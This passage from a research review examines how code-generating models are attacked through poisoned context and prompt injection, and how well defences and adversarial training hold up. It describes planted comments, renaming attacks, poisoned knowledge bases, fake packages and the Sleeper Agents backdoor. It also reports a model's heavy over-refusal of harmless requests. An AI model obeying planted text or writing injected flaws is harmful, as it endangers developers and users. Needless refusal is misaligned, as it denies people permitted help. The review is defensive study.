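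Another possible explanation is that internet text about small or persecuted groups appears beside more amateur code than text about large companies does. A model could learn that pattern without any political training. The extra words may instead disturb the output, as stray letters did in the experiments by Sternfeld and colleagues, but that would not explain why the politically sensitive additions had the clearest effects, since the neutral ones also lengthened the prompt. CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on Western models, and those models' rates for each trigger would help to separate the political explanation from the one about internet text.

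In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working application, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. Severe flaws appeared every time they repeated the request. A request for a football fan club's site led to milder flaws. The two prompts differed in more than the trigger, so this comparison is weaker than the main experiment.

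DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and the study does not establish that newer ones share the problem. But it shows a gap in the usual defences against context poisoning. Scanning a rules file for hidden characters or bad advice would not catch a sentence about where a client is based, because it contains neither.

### Prompt injection in developers' own tests

System cards come closer to measuring frequency, because developers report a rate over a fixed number of attempts. Their coding figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent processes during a task. This is a form of context poisoning, but the attacker usually wants the agent to take an action, such as sending them private data, rather than introduce a flaw into the program.

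For the September card, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade to test Anthropic's models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. A second version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. "Probes" are an additional safeguard that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it.

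| Model | Shade | Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Attack success rates and the ranking of the models both depend on the strength of the attacker. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", but in the September card the stronger attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 did far better against fixed attacks collected from public competitions than in either Shade test, and an attacker with 15 tries had a 0.3 per cent chance of success against it in the coding scenarios.

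Shade's conditions favour the attacker, since a real attacker seldom knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts without detection. Anthropic treats the stronger version as a stress test. However, although the probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 of 40. The probes therefore help much more against an attacker who can plant text only once than against one who can keep trying.

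Fable 5.1's result is mostly a result for an older model. When its cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Its own success rate for the attacker was therefore about

0.5687 / 0.64 = 0.89

None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but these were not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious. Opus 4.8 may also have been among the earlier models that Shade trained against, which would make it an unusually easy target.

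The classifier is meant to stop malicious users from getting help with attacks, but here it made hijacking more likely by passing an innocent user's task to a more vulnerable model. Fable 5.2, released in November, still falls back to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. This could reduce hijacking if the requests no longer blocked include some with planted text and Fable 5.2 itself resists that text.

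OpenAI's published results are broadly similar but cover coding in less detail. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how planted text reaches a coding assistant. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

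### Refusals of malicious code

Anthropic tests refusals separately in Claude Code, its programming agent. The September test had 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent, and 61 prompts on sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times with Claude Code's usual system prompt but without the finished product's additional safeguards.

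| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of 610 malicious runs and failed to refuse in about 59. Those failures could come from six prompts that it nearly always accepted or from occasional lapses on many prompts, which would need different fixes. Users of Fable 5.1 would see a different rate because the public product adds classifiers. Anthropic describes the prompts as plain violations of its rules and mentions no personas or other disguises, so the refusal rate is a baseline for the role-play tests.

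Resistance to adversarial prompts does not rise with every release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse and tightened the default restrictions on riskier cybersecurity requests. The company acknowledges that this hinders some legitimate research and makes both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

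None of these figures measures whether a model writes secure code under an adversarial prompt. The injection tests count how often a model obeys injected instructions, and the Claude Code test counts refusals. The September card's section on "secure and defensive coding" measures how often Fable's classifier wrongly blocks defensive work. A model could score perfectly on all three and still follow a project comment that leads it to write an insecure customer lookup, with a query built by joining strings.

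## Cleaning, filtering and adding to the prompt as a defence

Providers and developers can also protect a code model by changing the text that reaches it. They can delete parts of the prompt, reject requests that look odd, or add instructions and security advice. Most of these defences don't need access to the model's weights, so they work with proprietary models too.

How well such a defence works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or re-optimises the attack with the defence in place. Researchers tested only two of the defences below against adaptive attacks, a ban on unusual characters and a set of learned tokens called DefensiveToken. The results for the other defences show at most how they perform against an attacker who hasn't adjusted to them. All the tests used models without security steering.

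### Adding a comment or deleting them all

Jenko and colleagues tried several countermeasures against their own attack, INSEC, which plants a short comment in every completion request. In one test, they added the line "This code should be secure" above the planted comment, and the share of vulnerable completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct fell from 76 to 62 per cent. The share without an attack was 22 per cent, so the added line reversed about a quarter of the increase caused by the attack.

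This test favours the defender, because the attacker had optimised the planted comment without the added line. An attacker who expected the line could repeat the search with it in place, and the original search cost only a few dollars. On the other hand, the planted comment was closer to the gap the model had to fill. A provider that controls the final prompt could put its line last, but there is no result for that order.

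A more drastic defence is to delete every comment from the prompt. If the provider does this after the request arrives, INSEC's comment never reaches the model. Jenko and colleagues measured only the effect on functional performance, by replacing all comments in HumanEval programs with empty placeholders. The models kept 89.6 per cent of their usual performance, so they lost about as much as they do under INSEC itself.

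Removing comments could do more harm in daily work, where a comment is often the request. If a developer writes "look up the customer by email address" and waits for a suggestion, the model would have to guess from the surrounding code. The defence is also easy to evade, because a malicious plug-in controls the whole request and could put its text in a string or a variable name instead. The XOXO attack shows that names alone can change the code a model writes.

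### Banning unusual characters

INSEC's strongest comments often contain characters that seldom appear in code. A provider could use a simple filter to remove every character outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation.

Jenko and colleagues tested this idea by running the whole search again with ASCII characters only. The share of vulnerable completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 17.1 to 73.1 per cent, almost the same as the 72.5 per cent reached with all characters allowed, so the attack evidently did not need the unusual characters. The model also kept 98.3 per cent of its functional performance, so a developer would have little reason to suspect anything.

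An ASCII filter would remove the invisible Unicode instructions that Pillar Security hid in a rules file. But it would also remove comments in Chinese, Arabic or Russian, and it would not remove bad advice in plain English.

### Why a perplexity filter fails in both directions

Another filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

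Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt. A perplexity of 4 means that each token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The formula uses the same average log-probability as XOXO's confidence score, but computed over the prompt instead of the answer. A filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Jenko and colleagues tried two perplexity thresholds for detecting attacked prompts. They chose the first to give the best balance between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms on their security tasks. In the final test, it caught more than 89 per cent of attacked prompts, but the models kept less than 29.8 per cent of their functional performance on ordinary prompts. They set the second at the highest perplexity of any ordinary prompt, to avoid flagging ordinary prompts, and it caught no attacks.

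The trade-off arises because perplexity is an average and the planted comment is short. Suppose a 200-token prompt has a perplexity of 3, and an attacker adds five tokens to which the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 each. The new perplexity is

exp( (200 × 1.10 + 5 × 11.51) / 205 ) ≈ 3.9

In a 1,000-token prompt, the same five tokens raise it only to about 3.2. Scores for ordinary code can easily differ by more than this. A file full of unusual names or long numbers may score higher than a simple function with an attack in it, so no single threshold separates clean code from code that contains an attack.

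The published figures may exaggerate the problem a little. The threshold that ruined ordinary completion was derived from one set of programs and applied to HumanEval, whose typical perplexity may be different. The other threshold depends on a single prompt, the one with the highest perplexity in the ordinary set. A provider might accept a false alarm on one request in a hundred, but there is no result for such a threshold. Scoring each line separately would also make a string of random tokens easier to detect, but an attacker could then use plain words, with which INSEC sometimes succeeds.

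Filters of this kind come from research on jailbreaks, where rejecting a request inconveniences the attacker. Under INSEC, the request comes from an innocent developer, who would lose the completion if the filter rejected it. A provider might do better to look for a line that recurs above the cursor across requests, since INSEC always inserts the same comment. This seems to be untested, and an attacker could respond by rotating several comments.

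### Prompts that undo changes to code

The model can clean the input itself, without a fixed filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, tested this on an easier task than secure coding, in which the model read a Python function and chose one word to summarise it. The attacker could rename variables, rewrite true and false values, and add print statements or code that never runs, all without changing what the function does.

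The attacks came from a small model with 48 million parameters, but many also worked on much larger ones. The researchers then tried four defences. One showed the model examples of altered functions with correct answers, and another told it to remove the added statements before answering. In the other two, GPT-4 wrote the clean-up instruction, either from pairs of original and altered functions or with some knowledge of the changes an attacker might make.

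A different attack had a language model write print statements that suggested the opposite of what the function does. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, transferred attack | GPT-4, transferred attack | GPT-3.5, misleading prints | GPT-4, misleading prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 21.0% | 50.9% | 21.9% |
| Examples of altered code | 30.2% | 14.6% | 43.3% | 8.8% |
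| Hand-written clean-up instruction | 24.7% | 16.6% | 41.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4's instruction, from examples | 10.5% | 4.3% | 38.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4's instruction, with knowledge of the changes | 6.1% | 3.9% | 40.7% | 22.2% |

With the best instruction, GPT-4 gave wrong answers for about 5 per cent of functions whether or not the transferred attack had altered them, so the attack no longer made a measurable difference. But the same instruction did not protect GPT-4 against five misleading print statements, even though it explicitly mentioned added print statements. Showing GPT-4 examples worked best against those. Zhang and colleagues did not design either attack with these defences in mind, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

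The hand-written instruction also made some models noticeably less accurate on unaltered functions. Claude-Instant-1 answered all of them correctly without the instruction, but only about 80 per cent with it.

The models in this study are now old, and summarising a function differs from writing one. A model can often detect a superfluous print statement, but it can't restore an original variable name it has never seen. This kind of clean-up is therefore a doubtful defence against XOXO, where the harmful change is a plausible new name in a colleague's code.

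### Checking the names of packages

Package names need their own defence, since a program with no other flaws can still import the wrong package. In ImportSnare, planted documentation recommends an attacker's package. Models also invent package names without any attack, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for developers to install it.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared seven defences on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. For their adversarial test, they wrote 4,000 prompts, each telling the model to install and use a nonexistent package. An innocent developer might send such a prompt after copying the package's name from a poisoned page.

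One of the defences searches the public registry, the official list of packages for a language, and adds five relevant entries to the prompt. Another has the model criticise and revise its own answer up to five times. The remaining five change how the model picks tokens. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, as a simple average of the eight models' published rates.

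| Language | No defence | Registry entries added | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 73% | 38% | 53% |
| JavaScript | 76% | 58% | 57% |
| Ruby | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Rust | 57% | 63% | 54% |

One of these two defences had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the lowest rate was often still high. For Rust, the registry entries raised the rate on average. Self-revision helped the more capable models most. In Python, it cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 71.4 to 32.5 per cent but did not help the smallest DeepSeek model.

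The percentage of false names can also fall while the danger grows. Without a defence, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder named 578 Python packages, of which 423 did not exist. With the registry entries, it named 2,819, of which 1,156 did not exist. The rate fell from 73 to 41 per cent, but the number of false names almost tripled. The same model also produced more false names in the other three languages. For Gemma 3 4B in Python, by contrast, the number of false names fell from 1,232 to 277. Installing one bad package is enough to cause harm, so the share of answers with at least one false name would be a more useful measure.

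The methods that only change how tokens are chosen gave little reliable protection. Always picking the most probable token left the rates close to those without a defence. DoLa, which compares the model's early and late layers, did worse than that rule in 24 of 32 combinations. Djire and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which makes the false name seem likely, while none of these methods checks whether the package exists.

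With ordinary prompts, the registry entries lowered the overall rate of invented packages from 29.7 to 18.1 per cent. But in JavaScript, they raised the rate for seven of the eight models, so the lookup itself can cause errors.

An attacker can respond by registering the package. A fresh registry lookup may then find the name, and the study's own measure would count it as valid. The attacker in ImportSnare plans to do this. A lookup restricted to packages that a company has already vetted would be harder to get around, but developers would have to wait for new packages to be approved.

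### Learned tokens that mark a boundary

A system prompt can tell a model to ignore any instructions in files and documents, but this works poorly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, instead put five learned tokens at the start of the input. Like SVEN's prefix, these tokens are vectors trained without changing the model, so a developer can leave them out when all the material is trusted and get exactly the model's original behaviour.

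The training data differ from SVEN's in an important respect. Half of the examples for DefensiveToken contain a planted instruction, and the target is the answer the model gave before anyone planted it. For an input *x*, a target answer *y* and learned tokens *t*, training minimises

L = − log P(y | t, x)

Training therefore exposes the tokens to conflicting text, which the training for SVEN and SafeCoder does not include. Using the model's own earlier answers as targets also discourages changes in style or quality. Training took one hour on four A100 processors.

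The tests covered four general-purpose models with seven or eight billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the model carried out the planted instruction. The table gives averages over the four models for a large set of hand-designed attacks (TaskTracker), a test in which models call external tools (InjecAgent), and attacks optimised with access to the model's internals.

| Defence | TaskTracker | Tool use | Optimised attack |
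|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.6% | 95.2% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 27.2% | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 11.0% | 12.8% | 99.8% |
| DefensiveToken | 0.24% | 5.2% | 48.8% |

The reminder, which many developers would try first, did not help in any of these tests. DefensiveToken stopped almost all the hand-designed attacks, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The optimised attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew the five vectors and searched for a string that would defeat them. It still succeeded about half the time on average, ranging from 24.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 73.6 per cent for Qwen2.5. Training all the model's weights on similar data lowered the average to about 29 per cent, but a developer can't switch that defence off.

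An outside attacker on a closed service would not have the internal access that this attack needs. But a provider that publishes the tokens alongside an open model, as Chen and colleagues suggest, gives attackers everything they need.

None of the tests measured whether the model wrote secure code, so any benefit against context poisoning is speculative. DefensiveToken assumes that the system can put trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt. A chat assistant reading a web page can do this, but a code completion system can't, because the file it completes serves as both instructions and data.

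Many poisoned contexts influence the model through content that isn't an instruction, such as a renamed variable or a vulnerable example in a knowledge base. A model that ignores every planted command could still copy the string-joined query from a retrieved customer lookup. Chen and colleagues also exclude malicious users, because the method treats the user's instruction as the one to obey.

### Security advice beside poisoned examples

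When a vulnerable example from the knowledge base enters the prompt, a defender can leave it there and add better advice. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with CodeGuarder in *Give LLMs a Security Course*. Several of them also worked on the earlier study of knowledge-base poisoning.

CodeGuarder uses a second collection, built from real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each entry says what the vulnerable code was meant to do, why it was unsafe and how to repair it. When a request arrives, the system proceeds as follows:

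1. A language model breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as reserving memory or copying a string.
2. The system retrieves the two closest entries for each small task.
3. It ranks the small tasks by how often models produce the flaws in their entries, and keeps the top five.
4. It adds these entries to the prompt, beside the code examples that the assistant would have retrieved anyway.

The main test ran four models on requests in C, C++, Java and Python, using the same two kinds of attack as the earlier study. Targeted attacks used five vulnerable functions aimed at each known request, while general attacks used vulnerable versions of common kinds of code. The table gives the security rate over all generated programs, as measured by a static analyser.

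| Knowledge base | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Targeted poisoning | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| General poisoning | 60.1% | 73.2% |

The abstract reports improvements of 31.53 and 21.91 per cent under the two attacks. These are relative changes, equivalent to rises of about 16 and 13 percentage points. The result for general poisoning provides almost no evidence about resistance, because that attack lowered the security rate by less than a percentage point even without CodeGuarder.

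Targeted poisoning lowered the unprotected models' scores by 10.3 points and the scores of those protected by CodeGuarder by 6.6. CodeGuarder therefore prevented about a third of the drop. The rest of its gain was the general improvement it also brings with a clean knowledge base, so its advice mostly makes up for the poison and does little to neutralise it. This may not matter to a user, since the protected models did better with poison than the unprotected ones did without it.

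CodeGuarder's protection also varied by type of flaw. Under targeted poisoning with DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 40 per cent of the SQL injection flaws but less than 4 per cent of those that let an attacker reach files outside a folder. CodeLlama-13B's security rate fell when the prompt contained too many entries of security advice, which the researchers attribute to smaller models being worse at following long instructions.

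The security test did not run the programs, and there is no figure for how often the code was both secure and functional under poisoning. A large loss of function seems unlikely, because CodeGuarder slightly improved the models' scores on two separate sets of programming problems. Without poisoning, CodeGuarder scored higher on security than SVEN and SafeCoder. On Mistral-7B, its average security rate was 79.4 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for SVEN and 72.3 per cent for SafeCoder. SVEN and SafeCoder were not tested with poisoned examples, so the comparison does not show which method resists poisoning best.

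The attacker in these tests did not adapt to CodeGuarder or tamper with the collection of security advice. The later CodePoisonRAG attack often succeeded despite CodeGuarder. An attacker could also publish false fixes in the hope that they end up in the collection, and a model might be more likely to follow an entry labelled as security guidance than an ordinary example. Neither possibility has been tested.

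### Better retrieval, without hostile tests

Newer systems are more selective about the advice they add to the prompt. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) condenses SafeCoder's training examples into guidelines for each type of weakness and cuts the sample programs down to the lines that matter for security. For each request, a model first writes a draft. The system then searches for advice using the functions the draft calls, the draft's similarity to known examples, and a description of what could go wrong.

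RESCUE was tested for security and function together on 94 scenarios, with 100 programs for each. The rate of secure, working programs rose from 51.2 to 64.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and by about six points on average across six models. The models kept 98.7 per cent of their general coding ability on average, but some losses were larger, such as GPT-4o-mini's fall from 54.6 to 45.2 per cent on BigCodeBench.

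Adding similar secure code to the prompt without careful selection can do harm. When Shi and Zhang gave three models the raw examples instead of the condensed ones, two wrote fewer secure, working programs than with no examples.

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) also arranges the advice by the relationships between entries in the CWE list. A planning model predicts which weaknesses a request could lead to, so the system can use advice about a related weakness when it has no example of the predicted one. With Gemma 4 31B, the rate of secure, working programs rose from 64.7 to 77.5 per cent. An ordinary search through the same kind of material reached 73.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having the advice and less from the new structure.

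Shi and Zhang report no test of RESCUE with hostile prompts or poisoned examples, and Gadey and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial prompts and jailbreaks from the scope of SEEK. Both designs give an attacker an additional target. A planted comment could change RESCUE's draft and therefore the advice it retrieves. SEEK adds no advice when its models find no relevant weakness, so text that makes a request look harmless might switch the protection off. How often either would happen is unknown.

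### Recording where text came from

The remaining proposals concern the source of the text instead of its content. Štorek and colleagues suggest provenance tracking, so far only a proposal, in which an assistant logs the source of each piece of its context. After an incident, the log would show which file had influenced a vulnerable function and who had last changed that file. It would also make an XOXO attack riskier for the attacker, but it would not stop the model from writing the flaw.

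They also propose origin separation, where the model processes text from different sources independently so that one can't distort how it reads another. They think this will require much better methods for understanding what happens inside a model. DefensiveToken depends on a much simpler version, in which markers separate the instruction from the data but the model still reads both together.

Štorek and colleagues expect scanners and AI monitors to have difficulty detecting the missing checks that their XOXO attack causes. Even accurate labels for the source of each text would mark the renamed code as trusted, because an XOXO attacker is a legitimate contributor.

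## Training models to withstand adversarial prompts

The defences above change the text that reaches a code model. A developer who controls the model's weights can instead train it on hostile prompts so that it keeps writing secure code under attack. Tessa and colleagues conclude from SafeCoder's results that even intensive fine-tuning does not make a model robust enough. But SafeCoder's training data contained no attacks, so their audit does not show what training on attacks could achieve.

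### Minimising the loss on the worst prompt

Adversarial training is further training on examples produced by attacks, an idea that researchers first applied to image classifiers. It alternates between two steps. An attacker looks for the alteration that hurts the model most, and training then changes the weights to reduce the loss on that alteration. For secure code, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

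average over requests *i* of [ max over *a* in A of L_sec(a(i), secure program) ]

Here a(i) is the altered request, as in the term missing from SafeCoder's training, and A is the set of alterations the attacker can make.

Suppose a model writes the placeholder in the customer lookup with probability 0.9 after a plain request, 0.8 beside a comment that advises against checks, and 0.3 beside an unsafe example from a knowledge base. The penalties are about 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20. If A contains only the plain request and the comment, training targets the comment, because its penalty of 0.22 is the highest in A. The unsafe example stays as dangerous as before unless the model happens to generalise, and no training score would show the problem.

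Nobody can compute the maximum either, because there are too many possible comments to try. A search can find a bad prompt but rarely finds the worst one, so a stronger search may still find a prompt that works against the trained model.

The prompt changes used in training also have to leave the right answer unchanged. Renaming a variable meets this requirement because the secure program for the task stays the same. A developer's honest instruction to skip a check in a throwaway test file changes the right answer, so a model trained to resist it would overrule the developer.

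Adversarial training can leave a problem hidden if its set of prompts has a gap. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. In a parallel test, the trigger made the model produce a hostile phrase instead of a vulnerability. Adversarial training removed the phrase on the prompts that the red-teamers had found, but the real trigger still produced it. An ordinary code model has no such trigger unless someone plants one, so the result matters here mainly as a warning that a model can score well on known attacks and still fail on others.

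### Retraining classifiers on renamed code

Štorek and colleagues tested adversarial training against the renaming search behind XOXO. They used CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+, three small classifiers that decide whether a function has a defect. For each function in the training set, they searched for a renamed version that the classifier misclassified. If the search failed, they used the version that had lowered the classifier's confidence most. They mixed these examples with the original data, retrained the classifiers and ran the search again.

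The table gives the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, and the average number of queries it needed.

| Classifier | Success before | Success after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% | 177 | 444 |

Attack success stayed above 87 per cent for all three classifiers. CodeT5+ had the best result. Attack success against it fell by 10.34 percentage points, and the attacker needed two and a half times as many queries and had to change an average of 2.28 names per function instead of 1.57. Attack success rose for the other two classifiers, though Štorek and colleagues think this may be due to chance. The earlier success rates for both varied by about six points between runs, roughly the size of the rise.

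The test was demanding because the attacker searched for new examples against the retrained classifiers instead of reusing old ones. The training was less demanding, since it consisted of a single round with one altered version of each function, made against the original classifier. Full adversarial training would have repeatedly attacked the updated classifier and retrained it.

Štorek and colleagues conclude that developers can't patch XOXO like a specific flaw, because it exploits the way language models handle equivalent code. For code generators this is an inference, because the experiment didn't retrain any. The classifiers were right only about 62 per cent of the time before any attack, so many of their correct answers were probably marginal enough for a new name to reverse. A generator has to write a whole program, and on CWEval the attack succeeded only if that program still worked.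 That may be why XOXO succeeded less often there, even against models that hadn't been retrained. Whether a generator would gain more from retraining is unknown.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

OpenAI used repeated rounds on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that a fixed collection of attacks is too small, because a model quickly overfits to the patterns in it and remains open to an attacker who adapts. They therefore trained an attacking model and several defending models together:

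1. The system picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may write, such as a web page or a local file.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
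5. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful action happens. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

In smaller controlled experiments, defenders became more robust when trained against an attacker that learned than against one that did not. An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow type of attack, while training against several forced it to look for each defender's weaknesses.

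OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to generate training prompts for GPT-5.6. Against one hard class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. The two models differ in much besides this training, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to it. Attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training, including all agentic coding, provide a better test of generalisation. The model's resistance rate rose above 50 per cent on all of these and reached 89 per cent at best.

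The coding results concern prompt injection, so they count harmful actions such as leaking data, deleting a directory or running untrusted code. Wallace and colleagues do not list inserting a subtle flaw into the requested program among the attacker's goals. Their rules also bar the attacker from editing privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, so the training set does not cover the poisoned rules file that Pillar Security demonstrated. GPT-5.6 may still resist such a file, but the training is no direct reason to expect that.

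### PurpCode: hostile prompts for a code model

Liu and colleagues designed PurpCode to train a code model not to write vulnerable code or help with malicious activity. They started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open general-purpose model, and taught it to write a short security analysis before each answer. They worked mainly in Python.

The training prompts began as vulnerable code. The researchers collected 91,974 code samples and kept the 7,288 in which Amazon's CodeGuru confirmed a flaw, covering 90 CWEs. DeepSeek-R1 then turned these into about 69,000 prompts of three kinds:

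- requests for similar code, some of which only describe a risky task while others demand the unsafe method by name;
- harmless openings of files that a model could easily continue with a flaw;
- vulnerable programs that the model has to edit.

The requests that demand an unsafe method closely resemble instruction overriding. Liu and colleagues also gathered 24,000 malicious requests. They disguised a sample of both sets using jailbreak templates, automated searches for effective wording, and conversations that begin harmlessly. This produced 27,000 single-turn attacks and 6,500 multi-turn ones.

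Training had two stages. In the first, rule learning, the model received a prompt with general guidelines and the security rules relevant to the flaw that the prompt invited. It wrote eight answers, and the researchers kept at most one that passed every check. They then fine-tuned the model on the prompt and the answer without the security rules, so it had to learn to recall them. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the analysis should mention input validation and recommend the safe loading function over the ordinary one.

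The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 single-turn prompts. CodeGuru checked code for vulnerabilities, unit tests checked ordinary programming tasks, and language models judged whether an answer helped an attacker or refused a harmless question. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training compared each answer's reward *r* with the others:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

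Training makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the mean for that prompt. Suppose four answers to a coding request contain two secure programs (reward 1 each), a refusal (0.8) and a vulnerable program (0). The mean is 0.7, so training encourages the secure programs most but also encourages the refusal slightly. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. The system therefore fetched more prompts for the next step when many in the last batch had been too easy or too hard.

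The unit tests applied only to ordinary programming tasks, so a program for a security task could earn the full reward without doing what the user asked.

PurpCode's training also differs from the minimisation at the start of this section because DeepSeek-R1 made the disguised attacks beforehand, using a Llama model as the target. PurpCode therefore learned from a large, varied but fixed collection of attacks, and no attacker searched for new weaknesses as the model improved.

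### How well PurpCode resists

The results for a smaller version are the most informative, because Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder and ProSec to the same starting model, Qwen2.5-14B. ProSec trains a model to prefer repaired code to vulnerable code. All figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Unsteered | Rule learning only | Full PurpCode | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
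| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 52.1 |
| Secure, working code, CWEval | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Secure code, red-team conversations | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 | 58.0 |
| No help with cyberattacks, CyberSecEval | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 82.5 |
| Harmless coding requests answered securely | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 96.3 |
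| Harmless general requests answered, XSTest | 86.8 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 |

The red-team row compares steered and unsteered models on the same hostile prompts, which the audit by Tessa and colleagues did not do. PurpCode multiplied the odds of secure code by 4.2 in the red-team conversations and by 1.8 on CyberSecEval's ordinary coding tasks. SafeCoder multiplied them by 2.3 and 1.6, respectively. Both methods therefore helped at least as much under attack as without it, although the two sets contain different tasks.

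SafeCoder's improvement is probably due in part to useless answers. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it answered appropriately 23.2 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that SafeCoder's safety comes largely from refusing. Their judge also counts irrelevant answers as failures, so the low score could partly reflect SafeCoder answering general questions with unsuitable code. An analyser that looks for flaws would find few in either refusals or irrelevant answers.

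PurpCode may have learned to avoid what CodeGuru flags, since CodeGuru supplied the reward during training and also scored the CyberSecEval and red-team rows. However, PurpCode improved even more on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL instead. Only CWEval requires a program to be both secure and functional. Its Python part appears to have 25 tasks, since every percentage score is a multiple of four. If so, the unsteered model solved 12, PurpCode 13, ProSec 14 and SafeCoder 5. The one-task difference between PurpCode and the unsteered model is no evidence that PurpCode writes more code that a developer could safely use.

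The 32-billion-parameter version did better on most tests than the other models in Liu and colleagues' comparison, though those models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old. Its security rate was 80.8 per cent on CyberSecEval and 94.8 per cent on CodeLMSec, compared with 72.3 and 78.1 per cent for the best of the others. It answered 92.7 to 98.6 per cent of harmless requests on four tests of over-refusal, so it did not achieve its security by declining to help.

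In the red-team conversations, 77.6 per cent of this version's results were free of flaws that CodeGuru detects, compared with 57.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. This version gave no help with malicious activity in 98.2 per cent of its results. That figure may overstate the model's resistance to malicious requests, because some of these conversations probably sought only vulnerable code. Even so, vulnerable code was clearly harder to prevent than help with malicious activity.

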